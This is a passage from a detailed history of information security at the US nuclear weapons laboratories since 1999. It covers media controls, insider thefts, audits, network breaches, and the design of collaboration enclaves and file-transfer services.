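Scanning gave the laboratories a second chance to catch files that reviewers had missed. Lee's archives were on the open network for about five years, and even a program that searched only for suspicious file names might have found them. Tables of numbers and source code are probably harder for a scanning program to recognize than a report with "Secret" printed at the top.

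Lee made the 1997 tape entirely on the classified side, so neither two-person approval of transfers between computers nor a scan of unclassified files would have affected it. A seal over a hard drive shows that somebody has opened the machine, but it does not prevent a user from copying files to an approved tape drive. On May 11 Richardson announced further measures, which the Department of Energy (1999) described as "stringent controls" on removable media, removable drives and other devices that could download files. He also planned random audits of individual users and asked Congress for another $50 million over two years. "We're placing controls on people so they can't walk out with disks," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. to Tighten Nuclear Labs' Security*.

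Those controls were harder to put into effect than a rule about transfers, because people needed portable media for legitimate work. Better records of who held which document or disk would help find a culprit, but an Energy Department review, the *Interim Report*, acknowledged that an authorized person intent on espionage could still make unauthorized copies.

The department's own inspectors visited all three laboratories in 1999. Their director, Glenn Podonsky, reported the results at an October hearing, which the House Commerce Committee published as *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000). Los Alamos and Sandia were making progress on a joint nine-point plan for the three laboratories, and Podonsky considered their protection of classified computers adequate. Overall, he rated Los Alamos satisfactory and Livermore and Sandia marginal, the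 middle of three grades. The remaining weaknesses in computer security were mostly on the unclassified side. The most serious at Los Alamos was its vulnerability to insiders, including foreign nationals with accounts on a network that had many exploitable flaws.

Fred Upton, who chaired the hearing, was less impressed. He pointed out that the department's inspectors had identified most of these problems five years earlier, including the danger of unauthorized transfers of classified files. At that time, in about 1994, Lee was still filling his first nine tapes, and the laboratories and the department replied to the inspectors that better computer security was not worth the cost.

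In June 2000 Richardson ordered another review, of the loss of two hard drives at Los Alamos. The resulting report, *Science and Security*, records that the drives held sensitive nuclear information belonging to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team. The laboratory's director told Congress that his first reaction had been to ask how this could happen after the events of the previous year (Browne 2000, *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne*). Most of the 1999 measures governed the movement of files between computers and offered little protection against someone carrying away a drive.

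## 2000 to 2009: removing portable media and auditing the classified network

The classified tier is air-gapped, so anyone taking a large file out has to carry it on a disk, a tape, a flash drive or paper. Every high-profile security incident at Los Alamos had involved classified removable media, according to *Information Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. During the 2000s the laboratory got rid of most of its portable media and moved the data onto its classified network, so that network's security became more important.

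### From disks to servers

In 2003 Los Alamos was using 87,000 pieces of "accountable" media, meaning disks and drives that it had to track individually, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). With so many items, a record-keeping mistake could look like a theft. In November 2003 the laboratory could not account for nine items during a move to another building. The Department of Energy concluded that someone had probably destroyed them before the move, according to an earlier 2008 GAO report with the same main title. In 2004 two missing disks helped cause a shutdown of most of the laboratory, which gave managers a strong reason to own fewer disks.

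Los Alamos gathered many of the remaining items in central libraries. The main one was a "super vault-type room", modeled on facilities that banks use. Security professionals ran the room, which also offered scanning, printing and mailing of classified documents so that fewer people elsewhere had to handle them. By March 2008 the laboratory had cut its accountable media to about 4,300 pieces and kept 65 percent of them in this room. It had also reduced its vault-type rooms, secure rooms for storing and handling classified material, from 142 to 111. Guards also did more random searches of people leaving secure areas.

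These are large reductions, but the laboratory also had about 6,500 classified disks and drives that the rules did not require it to track individually. More than half of its classified removable media was therefore still outside the tracking system.

The more ambitious plan was to stop storing data on desktop computers. An ordinary desktop computer keeps programs and files on its own disk, so anyone who takes the disk takes the files. *Trusted Gate Closes on Thin-Client Computer Network Security Holes* (Hankins, 1999) describes an alternative that Sandia researchers were already studying in 1999. The user has a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, and all the programs and files stay on central servers. When a weapon designer opens a drawing, the server sends it to her screen and saves any changes she makes. She has no disk to lock in a safe at night, and a colleague in another building can open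 the same drawing without anyone carrying it there.

A laboratory that removes the disks from its computers must also disable the USB ports or lock them away, because a designer could otherwise plug in a flash drive and copy a drawing.

The laboratories could perhaps have started removing portable media earlier. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained documents from an August 2000 meeting at Livermore that set out a plan to remove it from the whole nuclear weapons complex. The plan was estimated to take less than six months and cost $10 million to $15 million, but the NNSA dropped it. POGO complained that six years later the agency was injecting glue into USB ports as a stopgap. The 2000 estimate was probably too optimistic, since Los Alamos alone went on to spend $48 million expanding its classified network, including the diskless technology.

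That expansion was necessary because the classified network had originally served only a small part of the site, so people in other buildings needed disks to share data. Los Alamos began extending the network in fiscal year 2003, and Congress provided $40 million for the work in 2005 and 2006. By December 2007, 94 of the laboratory's facilities had access to it.

The NNSA eventually ordered a full transition to diskless classified computing. In an undated progress sheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that it was on track to finish by the end of the fiscal year and had met its targets for reducing the number of classified computers that could use portable, writable media. It did not say how many computers it had converted. The sheet probably dates from between July 2007 and December 2008, the period covered by a security order that the laboratory was still carrying out at the time.

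### The Quintana case

The security order followed a theft that raised questions about the laboratory's control of its computer ports. In September 2005 Los Alamos began scanning classified documents into an archive that weapons developers could search. A subcontractor supplied scanners and workers. CBS News' *How Nuke Secrets Left Los Alamos* named one of the workers as Jessica Quintana. On October 17, 2006, after the project had ended, local police searched her home in a drug investigation. They found more than 200 classified documents on paper and a flash drive with images of classified documents, according to the Department of Energy inspector general's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (2007).

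Press accounts differ on what was taken. TIME's *Anger Over Nuclear Secrets Leak* described 1,500 weapons designs, but *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data* (Vaas, 2007) reported 1,500 pages and three flash drives. Pages seem much more likely, because 200 documents could easily fill 1,500 pages. Both Friedman and GAO mentioned only one drive with classified data.

Friedman's staff interviewed more than 80 people, and he published the results in November 2006 in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Quintana had worked in a vault-type room with rack-mounted classified computers, and nobody had disabled or secured any of the ports that could be used to copy data from them. After the seizure, the laboratory found open ports in many of its more than 2,700 classified work areas.

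The laboratory had bought locking racks after an incident in 2002 in which two hard drives seemed to be missing. Managers then decided that a rack inside a vault-type room did not need locking if its computers contained no removable media. They overlooked that anyone with a flash drive could create removable media at an open port. Officials conceded that locked racks could have prevented the copying.

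The same room held at least one unclassified computer with open ports and a connection to the protected tier and the internet. Although the classified network was still air-gapped, somebody could have carried a file from a classified computer to this one on a flash drive in seconds and then sent it anywhere.

Disabling the ports would not have stopped Quintana from taking the paper documents out of the vault. Her job was to scan and index documents, which did not require printing, but administrators routinely gave every user access to a fast classified printer. It printed on both sides of the page, and many of the seized documents were double-sided. Her co-workers said they could not hear the printer over the noise in the room. Diskless computers would not have prevented this either, because users could still print files from the server and carry out the pages.

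### Uneven enforcement

Los Alamos had known about the ports. Some offices covered them with tamper-evident tape and others disabled them in software, but the laboratory never adopted one solution for every office. In the spring of 2006, several months before the scanning project ended, members of an email group on diskless computers warned that it would be a "simple matter" to plug in a recording device and copy files. They sent copies of the messages to the NNSA's local office.

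Richardson's 1999 measures called for strict controls on ports that people could use to download files. Seven years later, Friedman found that neither the department nor the NNSA had put the requirement into its computer security policy, and that Los Alamos had not fully carried it out.

Supervision was also weak. Many employees were both system administrator and security officer for the same computers, so they approved their own decisions. In a survey that about 80 percent of the laboratory's organizations had answered, 62 percent of the security officers listed may have held both roles. The officer responsible for Quintana's room told investigators the job was too large for one person. The officer seldom visited the room and did not know about the scanning project. Testers who reviewed the room's security plan in June 2006 missed the open ports.

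Federal officials had not caught the problem either. The NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half people for this work, and they reviewed security plans on paper without visiting the rooms. A separate Energy Department office normally inspected the classified systems every two years but had not done so for about four.

Friedman thought the root cause was a person's apparently deliberate decision to ignore security training. This seems to describe the theft accurately, but the laboratory's job was to make such a decision hard to carry out. He was also disturbed that the police had discovered the loss by accident, and thought it might otherwise never have been found. The laboratory had apparently noticed nothing in the two months since the project ended.

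After the discovery, managers said they had secured virtually all the vulnerable ports and collected the flash drives, though Friedman's staff did not have time to verify this. In July 2007 the department proposed penalties of $3 million against the University of California, which had run Los Alamos until June 2006, and $300,000 against Los Alamos National Security, the group of contractors that had replaced it. The department also ordered the new contractor to take 14 actions by December 2008 or risk fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day.

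### The 2007 email spill

Three months after the police search, some of the people responsible for fixing the laboratory's security mishandled classified information. On January 19, 2007, Harold P. Smith, a consultant to the contractor's board, used ordinary email on his laptop to send a message about the composition of nuclear weapons. TIME, citing unnamed sources, reported that he sent it to at least two board members, who passed it on to at least three more before anyone raised the alarm. Brian (2007), the executive director of POGO, listed the sender as a board member and dated the incident to June, when it became public.

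The message traveled between ordinary computers on the internet, so the classified network did not fail. Disabled ports, diskless computers and an air gap control what leaves a classified machine, but they do not control what a person types on a laptop. Software that scans outgoing email might have caught the message, but only if it had passed through a server running that software.

Officials could respond only after the message had been sent. They seized the computers, and technicians reportedly purged University of California servers that might have relayed it. TIME reported that the data did not appear to have reached an enemy, but that copies might remain on other servers along its route.

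Samuel Bodman, the energy secretary, called the incident "human error, not a failure of security systems", according to Vaas. He was right that the network had not failed, but he also wrote that people had recognized and reported the error immediately, which is hard to reconcile with TIME's account that at least two recipients forwarded the message first. Members of Congress complained that officials had testified about security at Los Alamos without mentioning the spill, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers say Los Alamos contractors officials breached security*.

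The department put the spill in the most serious of its four categories, but that category was common. From October 2002 through June 2007, Los Alamos reported 57 incidents that had exposed or might have exposed classified information, and 37 of them were in the most serious category. A source told Vaas that the category had its own levels and that this spill was not at the highest.

The problem extended beyond board members and Los Alamos. The department counted 356 violations of its rules on classified information across all its sites in 2007. In 2008 it warned the operators of all three laboratories that they had not done enough to keep classified information out of insecure email, according to Lobsenz, in *DoE Raps Nuke Lab Operators On Errant Classified E-Mails*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2008 Annual Report* on enforcement counted 434 incidents that year that broke rules on protecting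 classified information. The two totals may not be comparable, and any increase could reflect better reporting.

### GAO's audit of the classified network

The Los Alamos classified network had more than 3,900 computers and other devices and about 3,800 users when GAO audited it. It could hold information up to Secret Restricted Data, but not Top Secret data or one particularly restricted category of weapons data. From November 2008 to July 2009, the auditors tested five systems critical to the laboratory's weapons work. They also examined security plans, policies, spending and the training records of 176 people with special privileges or security duties.

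GAO found weaknesses in five areas. It put the specific examples in a classified report, so readers of the public version cannot tell how easy any of the weaknesses would have been to exploit. The last column of the table describes what each kind of weakness could mean on a network that nobody can reach from the internet.

| Area | What GAO found | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The laboratory did not always manage passwords securely or use one-time passcodes. | An insider could guess a colleague's password and work under the colleague's name. |
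| Authorization | Users had more access than their jobs required, and computers ran unnecessary services. | A user could read files without a need-to-know. |
| Encryption | The laboratory encrypted data but did not always follow NNSA policy. | Someone with access to the cables or servers might be able to read the data. |
| Monitoring | The laboratory recorded logins but missed other events. | A theft might leave too little evidence for investigators. |
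| Configuration | The laboratory had not dealt effectively with some software vulnerabilities. | Malicious software that arrived on a disk could exploit them. |

The laboratory also did not mark files on the network with their classification level or keep an inventory of them. The markings were in one sense unnecessary, because the laboratory protected everything at the Secret Restricted Data level. But without an inventory, it did not know which files it had and could not tell whether people were reading files they should not see. The file store of the 1970s had required a label for every file, although users could choose the wrong one.

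Isolation makes these weaknesses much less dangerous than they would be on an open network. GAO acknowledged that Los Alamos had taken steps to isolate the network, and it worried mainly about "a knowledgeable insider". But 3,800 people already had accounts. One of them could guess a colleague's password, open files from a project she did not work on, and leave either no record or one that pointed to the colleague. She would still have to get the files out, and disabled ports and searches at the door would make that harder.

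The move from disks to servers made some of this worse. A stolen disk exposed only its own contents, but a user with too much access to a server could browse the work of many projects. Centralizing the data was still sensible because servers, unlike disks, can record who opens a file. That benefit depends on the laboratory keeping those records, and GAO found that they were incomplete.

The laboratory tested its systems every year, but GAO's tests found numerous vulnerabilities that the laboratory had missed. The laboratory also had not yet planned how to correct 104 weaknesses that it had itself found in the five systems. GAO blamed much of this on decentralized management. Each division managed its own computers on the network, and the central security office could not force the divisions to follow the laboratory's policies.

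Los Alamos and the NNSA also disagreed about funding. Los Alamos spent about $433 million on the classified network in fiscal years 2001 through 2008, in 2009 dollars. Of that, $322 million went to supercomputing and $45 million to the core security program, though the security figure leaves out some management costs. The Roadrunner supercomputer alone cost about $98 million, more than twice as much as eight years of the core security program. For fiscal year 2008 the laboratory asked for $27 million to protect its classified and unclassified networks and received $18 million. It said such shortfalls limited its ability to repair software and introduce stronger logins. The NNSA replied that the requests exceeded the money available and that it had weighed the risks at each site.

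A larger budget would not have solved every problem, because marking files and giving a central office authority over the divisions depend mostly on management. Federal oversight also remained limited, with two people in the NNSA's local office overseeing computer security in February 2009. NNSA officials wanted four, but the office's manager thought two were enough.

The NNSA responded to the audit on the laboratory's behalf and generally agreed with it, but asked for more credit for recent progress. Its associate administrator, Michael Kane, wrote that the laboratory had dealt with or was working on several of the main technical problems, according to Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says*. He argued that it was too early to judge whether the improvements would last. His point about timing was fair, because Los Alamos had completed the actions in the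 2007 order only in December 2008, when the audit was already under way. The NNSA's local office certified in January 2009 that all the actions were complete, but GAO still found significant weaknesses during its visits. GAO agreed to recommend another assessment 12 months after the laboratory had carried out the order, but did not credit the reported repairs because it had not tested them.

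## From 2002: break-ins on the unclassified side and the separate zones for collaborators

The laboratories' unclassified networks connect to the internet, unlike the classified network that GAO audited, and hackers have repeatedly broken in through that connection. Sandia and Los Alamos both had break-ins between 2003 and 2020, and in 2025 hackers got into part of the NNSA. Officials have not reported a loss of classified information in any of these cases, but in 2007 hackers took a large amount of data from the protected tier at Los Alamos. During the same period, the laboratories were moving outside collaborators, many of them foreign, off the networks that held their most sensitive unclassified files.

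### Titan Rain at Sandia

In September 2003 hackers broke into Lockheed Martin, the defense company whose subsidiary then ran Sandia. Several months later Sandia was attacked in a very similar way. Time's *The Invasion of the Chinese Cyberspies* reported in 2005 that federal investigators called the campaign Titan Rain. The campaign also hit NASA, the World Bank and Redstone Arsenal, an Army missile base, among others.

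Shawn Carpenter, a Sandia analyst who worked on the case, said he had never seen hackers move so fast. They took over a hidden part of a hard drive, compressed as many files as they could and sent them to computers in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan, and from there to mainland China. Then they erased their traces and left a small program that let them back in. An attack took 10 to 30 minutes, so the weekly profiles that Los Alamos relied on in the 1990s would have been far too slow to stop one.

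Time did not report which Sandia network the hackers entered or what they took. The files stolen in the wider campaign were unclassified, though many were export-controlled. Sandia kept its sensitive files on the protected tier, so if the hackers took similar files from Sandia, they had probably reached that tier.

The intruders needed an internet connection to send the files out and to get back in later, so their method would have failed against an air-gapped machine. But Time did not describe any attempt on Sandia's classified network, which makes the case weak evidence of what the air gap can withstand.

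Working at night, Carpenter traced the hackers to three routers in Guangdong, a province in southern China. He planted code in one of the routers that emailed him whenever the hackers connected, and within two weeks he had almost 23,000 messages. The Chinese government called the accusations "totally groundless", and American officials told Time they did not know whether the hackers worked for a government, a company or themselves.

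Sandia fired Carpenter for using confidential information from his job in this pursuit, and he lost his Q clearance. He later won $4.3 million in a lawsuit over his dismissal, according to Schneier on Security's *Interview with Sandia Whistleblower*. In the interview, Carpenter said he had used similar methods before to recover stolen Sandia password files. Such files would have been especially valuable if Sandia had achieved its 1996 aim of giving each person one password for the whole unclassified network.

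### The 2007 attack on Los Alamos

On November 9, 2007, Los Alamos told its employees that hackers had broken into the yellow network, its protected tier. According to Nextgov's *National labs suffer cybersecurity breaches* (2007), the laboratory admitted that the hackers had removed "a significant amount of data" but would not describe the data while the investigation continued. A spokesman told Waterman (*U.S. labs under cyberattack*, 2007) that the hackers had compromised fewer than ten computers. They must have picked machines that held a lot of data, or used those few to collect files from elsewhere on the network.

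Los Alamos did not disclose how the hackers got in. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which the Energy Department also oversees, suffered a break-in that began on October 29. Hackers sent its staff seven kinds of fake email, including an announcement of a scientific conference. About 11 people opened the attachments, which let the hackers steal a database of visitors' personal details. Oak Ridge's director believed the attack was part of a coordinated attempt on many laboratories, but Los Alamos would not comment on whether the two cases were related.

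Livermore received about 1,000 emails with suspicious attachments in October and November. A spokesman told ABC News that the lab's security systems had stopped the attack and no data had been lost (*Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs*, 2007). FBI and Homeland Security officials believed the attacks came from China. Waterman was more cautious, noting that hackers anywhere could have worked through hijacked Chinese computers, which were very common.

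The air gap seems to have kept the hackers out of the classified network, since the computers involved were all unclassified. The firewall between the internet and the protected tier did not stop them. In 2007 the laboratory's firewalls and other defenses blocked more than 10 million probes a month, but the network also received about 2 million legitimate emails a month, and a well-written fake email looks like a legitimate one.

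A theft from the protected tier can do serious harm even if the thief takes no classified files. The yellow network held UCNI, unclassified naval reactor information, export-controlled data, companies' trade secrets, confidential information from foreign governments and employees' Social Security numbers. A thief might learn from some of the UCNI how the laboratory guarded its nuclear material.

### Intrusions through commercial software

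Hackers can also get in through software that a laboratory has bought and trusts. In December 2020 officials found suspicious activity on networks at Sandia and Los Alamos (Bertrand, 2020, *US nuclear weapons agency breached amid massive cyberattack*). The hackers had compromised SolarWinds, a company that sold network management software to hundreds of government and private customers.

At first officials did not know whether the hackers had accessed any files. A day later, the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) stated that the malicious software was confined to "business networks only" and had not affected the department's essential national security work. E&E News' *'This is bad.' Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft* reported that Los Alamos and Sandia referred reporters to the department's statement. The department did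 not use the laboratories' terms "open", "protected" and "classified", but business systems normally belong on the protected tier.

In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, that let them run their own code on an organization's servers. Microsoft had issued a patch, but it did not fully fix the flaw. Microsoft identified three Chinese groups using SharePoint flaws, starting as early as July 7 (Salem, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, 2025). The attacks reached the Energy Department on July 18 and affected systems at the NNSA, according to Reuters' *US Fermilab hit in cyberattack targeting Microsoft's SharePoint, Bloomberg News reports* (2025).

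None of these accounts names Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia as a victim. The press identified two other sites, one of which was Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory outside the weapons program. The hackers tried to get into Fermilab's SharePoint servers but reached no sensitive or classified data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lab Once Key to God Particle Research Hit by SharePoint Hack* (2025).

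The other was the NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in the stockpile. CSO Online reported the breach, and Slashdot summarized the report in *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*. The summary dates the intrusion to August but also puts federal responders at the plant by early August, so the hackers may have entered in July. Sandia engineers many parts of the kind the plant makes, so a theft in Kansas City could expose Sandia's work even if nobody touched Sandia's network.

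The department said the attack had affected a very small number of systems, partly because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud services and the flaw was in servers that customers ran themselves. It did not say which tier those systems belonged to. A spokesman told ProPublica that the department knew of no compromise of sensitive or classified information "at this time". That statement does not rule out that the hackers took something, and it is little evidence of how well any boundary above those servers worked.

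### Foreign collaborators on the protected tier

In September 2008, ten months after the theft from the yellow network, GAO published an audit of the network, which had more than 25,000 devices and 13,000 users. As of May 2008, 688 of the users were foreign nationals, and 301 of those (44 percent) came from countries, including China, India and Russia, that the Energy Department considered sensitive for reasons of national security, nuclear proliferation or terrorism. A significant number of these people also had permission to log in from outside the laboratory.

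GAO did not accuse any of them of theft, and they made up a small part of the network's users. But export control law applies regardless of a person's intentions. If a foreign postdoc can open an export-controlled simulation code without a license, the laboratory may have broken the law.

The controls inside the network were too weak to reliably keep her away from such files. Los Alamos checked people carefully when they first logged in, using a token card, a PIN and a code that worked only once. After that, a user could create a simple password for file sharing and email, which anyone who learned it could use without the card. Administrators shared default passwords for some equipment. They also controlled internal firewalls and switches over unencrypted connections, so an intruder who could watch the traffic might learn how to reconfigure them.

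Other weaknesses would have helped the 2007 hackers. The email system still accepted attachment types that could install malicious software, and the laboratory had not applied a critical operating system patch. It often scanned the network for known flaws, but the scans left out databases.

GAO recommended further reducing foreign nationals' access where appropriate. The laboratory replied that the share of foreign nationals with remote access had fallen steadily for five years. The NNSA agreed with GAO's general conclusions but did not comment on the individual recommendations.

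The laboratory would also have lost some of its collaborators if it had cut access further. The alternative was to have them work on a separate network from which they could not reach the sensitive files. By the time of the audit, Los Alamos had a small network for outside collaboration, and Sandia had been planning one for years.

### Sandia's plan for a limited network

In 1999, Sandia's chief information officer started a project to deal with outsiders the laboratory knew little about, such as foreign visitors, on the protected tier. *Sandia Extended Network* (Gomez and Gossage, 2002) sets out what a separate network for them would need. Sandia treated everyone on the protected tier as having a common need-to-know, so a user could reach any machine or file that did not have its own access controls. This was convenient for employees but made little sense for a visiting student who needed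 one data set.

By July 2002 Sandia was limiting outsiders' access with filters in its network equipment, and Gomez and Gossage listed several faults in this arrangement:

- The filters recognized computers but not people, so they could not apply different rules to two people using the same machine.
- Sandia grouped outsiders so coarsely that some could reach one another's computers.
- An outsider who had permission to use one server could try to log in from there to other machines on the protected tier.
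- Nobody kept a full record of who had connected to what.
- The arrangement could support only a few hundred outsiders, and only with difficulty.

The third fault was probably the most dangerous. A filter that lets someone reach server A but not server B is of little use if server B accepts connections from server A.

Four network architects scored three options on 31 criteria covering security, cost, administration, goodwill and other matters. Splitting the protected tier into general and limited parts averaged 3.52, keeping everyone on one network averaged 2.32, and moving the outsiders to the existing open network averaged 2.15. The margin was large, but only four people did the scoring, and Gossage was one of them.

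The new network was to serve about 500 people at first and up to 5,000 if necessary. Employees on the general part could still reach everything on the limited part, but a firewall would stop outsiders on the limited part from reaching the general part. Gomez and Gossage allowed "absolutely no exceptions" to this, warning that exceptions would put Sandia back where it started. The rule was sensible, since an outsider with an exception could reach the general network and everything there that lacked its own protection.

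Sandia's designers worried less about outsiders who worked on site, assuming they would break the rules only by accident. If some had turned out to be spies, Sandia would have had to control physical access to cables and computers much more strictly.

Rarick's 2007 count of Sandia's machines had no separate entry for the extended network. More than three quarters of the machines listed were on the protected tier. Sandia had about 19,000 registered users, including about 8,000 contractors and 2,000 visitors. With so many users from outside the permanent staff, Sandia had good reason to doubt that everyone on one large network needed to know the same things.

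### The turquoise network

GAO found four unclassified subnetworks at Los Alamos in 2008. Besides the yellow network, there was one for the laboratory's public presence on the internet, one that let visitors check their email, and one for scientific collaboration on supercomputers. The collaboration network matches the turquoise network Mohd-Yusof described three years later.

Collaborators logged in to turquoise machines from the internet through a gateway computer called wtrw. Unlike the yellow network, turquoise did not require a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a distant computer work as if it were on the laboratory's own network. Turquoise had its own file system, so a collaborator who broke through the permissions on a user's files could still reach only turquoise files. It also had no connection to the large tape archive.

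Access to the yellow network was tighter. Foreign nationals needed special approval to use it and to reach it remotely. All remote users had to connect through a web portal from a government-owned computer.

By 2011 Los Alamos had put most of its unclassified supercomputing on the turquoise network. The four main turquoise clusters accounted for about 95 percent of the production capacity that Mohd-Yusof listed as unclassified. This helped collaborators, but turquoise did not allow export-controlled codes. Scientists who ran them had to use the small machines on the yellow network or, if their work and clearance justified it, a classified network. The shortage of computing for export-controlled work may be one reason Los Alamos later added a Restricted Enclave to turquoise beside the Collaborative Enclave.

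Dividing a network also makes it harder to move data quickly. Martinez and colleagues explained that a firewall adds a small delay for every packet it inspects, and that some data sets at Los Alamos exceeded 100 terabytes. The laboratory therefore put large transfers on separate machines and private networks, away from ordinary users, and accepted that a path built for speed might not have the best security. The theft of a few gigabytes would be hard to notice among transfers of that size.

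### Livermore's enclave

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used to keep its unclassified supercomputers on its enterprise network, alongside employees' desktop computers. In an undated bulletin, probably from 2010, the lab announced that it would move them to a separate enclave with three zones. Most of the machines went into the Collaboration Zone, the open tier. A few smaller ones went into the Restricted Zone, the protected tier, and an Infrastructure Zone held storage for both.

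The laboratory presented this as a way to collaborate more with outside partners, not as a response to break-ins. The partners included people from sensitive countries, whom it planned to admit to the Collaboration Zone that October. Users of that zone would no longer need a VPN. In exchange, the laboratory restricted connections from the zone to its desktop network and stopped desktop computers from attaching the supercomputers' file systems as if they were local disks.

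The main rules today, listed below, come from the laboratory's general guidance and from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*.

| | Collaboration Zone | Restricted Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Information allowed | Export-controlled information and CUI, except UCNI and NNPI | The same, plus UCNI and NNPI |
| Login from the internet | One-time code from an ordinary token | VPN, then a PIN and a code from a separate Restricted Zone token |
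| Login to a machine in the other zone | Not allowed | Allowed, with an ordinary token or a stored key |
| Laboratory's business systems | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Home directories | Separate | Separate |
| Archive | For people without Restricted Zone accounts | For Restricted Zone users, from Restricted Zone machines only |
| Shared program directory | Read and run | Read, run and change |

Neither zone may hold classified information, which belongs in the Secure Computing Facility. That facility is physically isolated from both zones and can hold information classified up to Secret Restricted Data.

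The rules on content are not fully consistent. Livermore's general guidance allows export-controlled information in the Collaboration Zone, but the access rules specify "no sensitive content" for nearly all of that zone's storage. "Sensitive" presumably means UCNI and NNPI. A new user could reasonably conclude that an export-controlled code is forbidden there, but that mistake would be safe. Storing prohibited information there by mistake would be worse because, according to the laboratory, most of the zone's resources are accessible from the public internet.

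Livermore's login rules depend on where a person connects from. A stored key is a file that lets its owner log in without typing a code, so anyone who copies the file may be able to log in too. Livermore accepts these keys for logins between machines inside the enclave, but not for logins from the internet or from desktop computers. Some users from Los Alamos and Sandia don't need a Livermore token, because Livermore accepts a login their own laboratory has already checked.

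### What an intruder in the Collaboration Zone can reach

Suppose a hacker tricks a university physicist into revealing a current login code and gets into a Collaboration Zone machine. He then finds a flaw in its operating system that gives him full control.

1. He tries to log in to a Restricted Zone machine. The enclave does not permit the connection, even if he has stolen a valid password.
2. He tries the laboratory's business systems, and the enclave doesn't permit this either.
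3. He tries to hide a Trojan horse in the shared program directory, hoping that somebody in the Restricted Zone will run it. His machine can read and run the programs there but cannot change them. This holds only if the file server also refuses the change, because he controls everything on his own machine.
4. He reads whatever he can find in the Collaboration Zone. This may include export-controlled codes and other people's unpublished results.

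This is a big improvement on a single network, because a break-in on Livermore's open tier should stay there. Under the arrangement Gomez and Gossage criticized at Sandia, an outsider on one server could try to move to others on the protected tier.

The barrier has some gaps. A user on a Collaboration Zone machine can open a Restricted Zone website by entering a code from the Restricted Zone token twice, so at least one server on the protected side accepts some traffic from the Collaboration Zone. Connections that start in the Restricted Zone also carry data both ways, so a scientist there who logs in to a Collaboration Zone machine could copy back a file that a hacker has altered.

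### What can leak downward

Livermore's rules do much less to stop sensitive files from moving down to the Collaboration Zone. A scientist with accounts in both zones can log in to it from the Restricted Zone and copy a file across. Transfers out of the classified tier have required a second person's approval since 1999, but the access rules for these two zones contain no such requirement. They prohibit sensitive content in the Collaboration Zone and rely on users to comply.

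The shared program directory shows that Livermore took tampered software more seriously than leaks. Programs running in the Restricted Zone may write to the directory, which has a lower security level and can be read from the Collaboration Zone. Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down would forbid this, but Biba's rules would allow it because data moves from the more trustworthy zone to the less trustworthy one. The directory therefore protects people in the Restricted Zone from tampered software, but one of them could save a file of UCNI there, where the Collaboration Zone could read it.

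Shared storage was a bigger weakness when the enclave was new. In a second bulletin, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told users to move data between the zones through one of the large temporary file systems, which both zones could use. This repeated part of the design of the old shared file store at Los Alamos. As a precaution, Livermore required Restricted Zone users to keep the programs they ran in their own zone's directories and not in the shared file systems, presumably because somebody in the other zone could have replaced programs stored there.

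The zones now have separate large file systems, and sensitive files are allowed on the restricted one. For convenience, a Restricted Zone machine called rzslic can also use the Collaboration Zone's file system. A scientist on rzslic can still copy a file to the Collaboration Zone with one command, but Livermore knows which machine to watch.

The archive rule is stricter. Anyone with a Restricted Zone account must use the restricted archive, even for unclassified results they produced on a Collaboration Zone machine and could safely have kept there. This is inconvenient, but people who work in both zones don't have to decide which archive each file belongs in.

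These rules suit a laboratory that worries more about hackers than about its own staff. A person with a Restricted Zone account can already read the sensitive files her work requires, and she could presumably leak them through her desktop computer. But a scientist could accidentally expose UCNI by copying the wrong directory to a zone that foreign collaborators use, and nothing in the published access rules would stop her.

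### Direct login to Los Alamos

The protected side of Livermore's enclave now connects to Los Alamos as well. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a scientist on a Restricted Zone machine can log in directly to Rocinante, a cluster in the Restricted Enclave of the turquoise network. She needs a Los Alamos account and a Kerberos ticket from Livermore, a temporary electronic proof that Livermore has checked her identity. The earlier route, through a gateway called ihpc-gate, has been retired. To reach the Collaborative Enclave, she must still go through the wtrw gateway with a Los Alamos token card.

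The direct route saves the scientist a step and leaves one fewer gateway to defend, but it makes Los Alamos partly dependent on Livermore's security. A hacker who took over a Restricted Zone machine might be able to use a logged-in scientist's ticket to enter Rocinante under her name until the ticket expired.

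## How files and machines move between tiers today

A scientist on Livermore's protected tier can log in to a machine at Los Alamos, but not to Livermore's own classified tier. Livermore Computing, the laboratory's supercomputing center, runs the File Interchange Service (FIS), which moves files between Livermore's two tiers and is the best documented transfer system at the three laboratories. Unclassified files usually move up to the classified tier over a one-way link and need no review first. Files moving down travel on tape after two derivative classifiers have approved them.

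### Tapes in both directions

The service began under the name Hermes and used tape for all transfers. The August 2006 edition of Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual* describes two computers, Reebok on the unclassified side and Nike on the classified side. Users left files on one computer, and operators copied them to the other by tape. Most transfers took less than an hour.

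Two people had to perform and witness every upward transfer. Moving an unclassified file up discloses nothing, so the rule was probably aimed at the operators, since somebody who loads a tape into a drive on a classified computer could also copy classified files onto it. On weekends there was usually only one operator, so routine transfers stopped. A user who couldn't wait until Monday could phone the operations office, walk over and serve as the second person.

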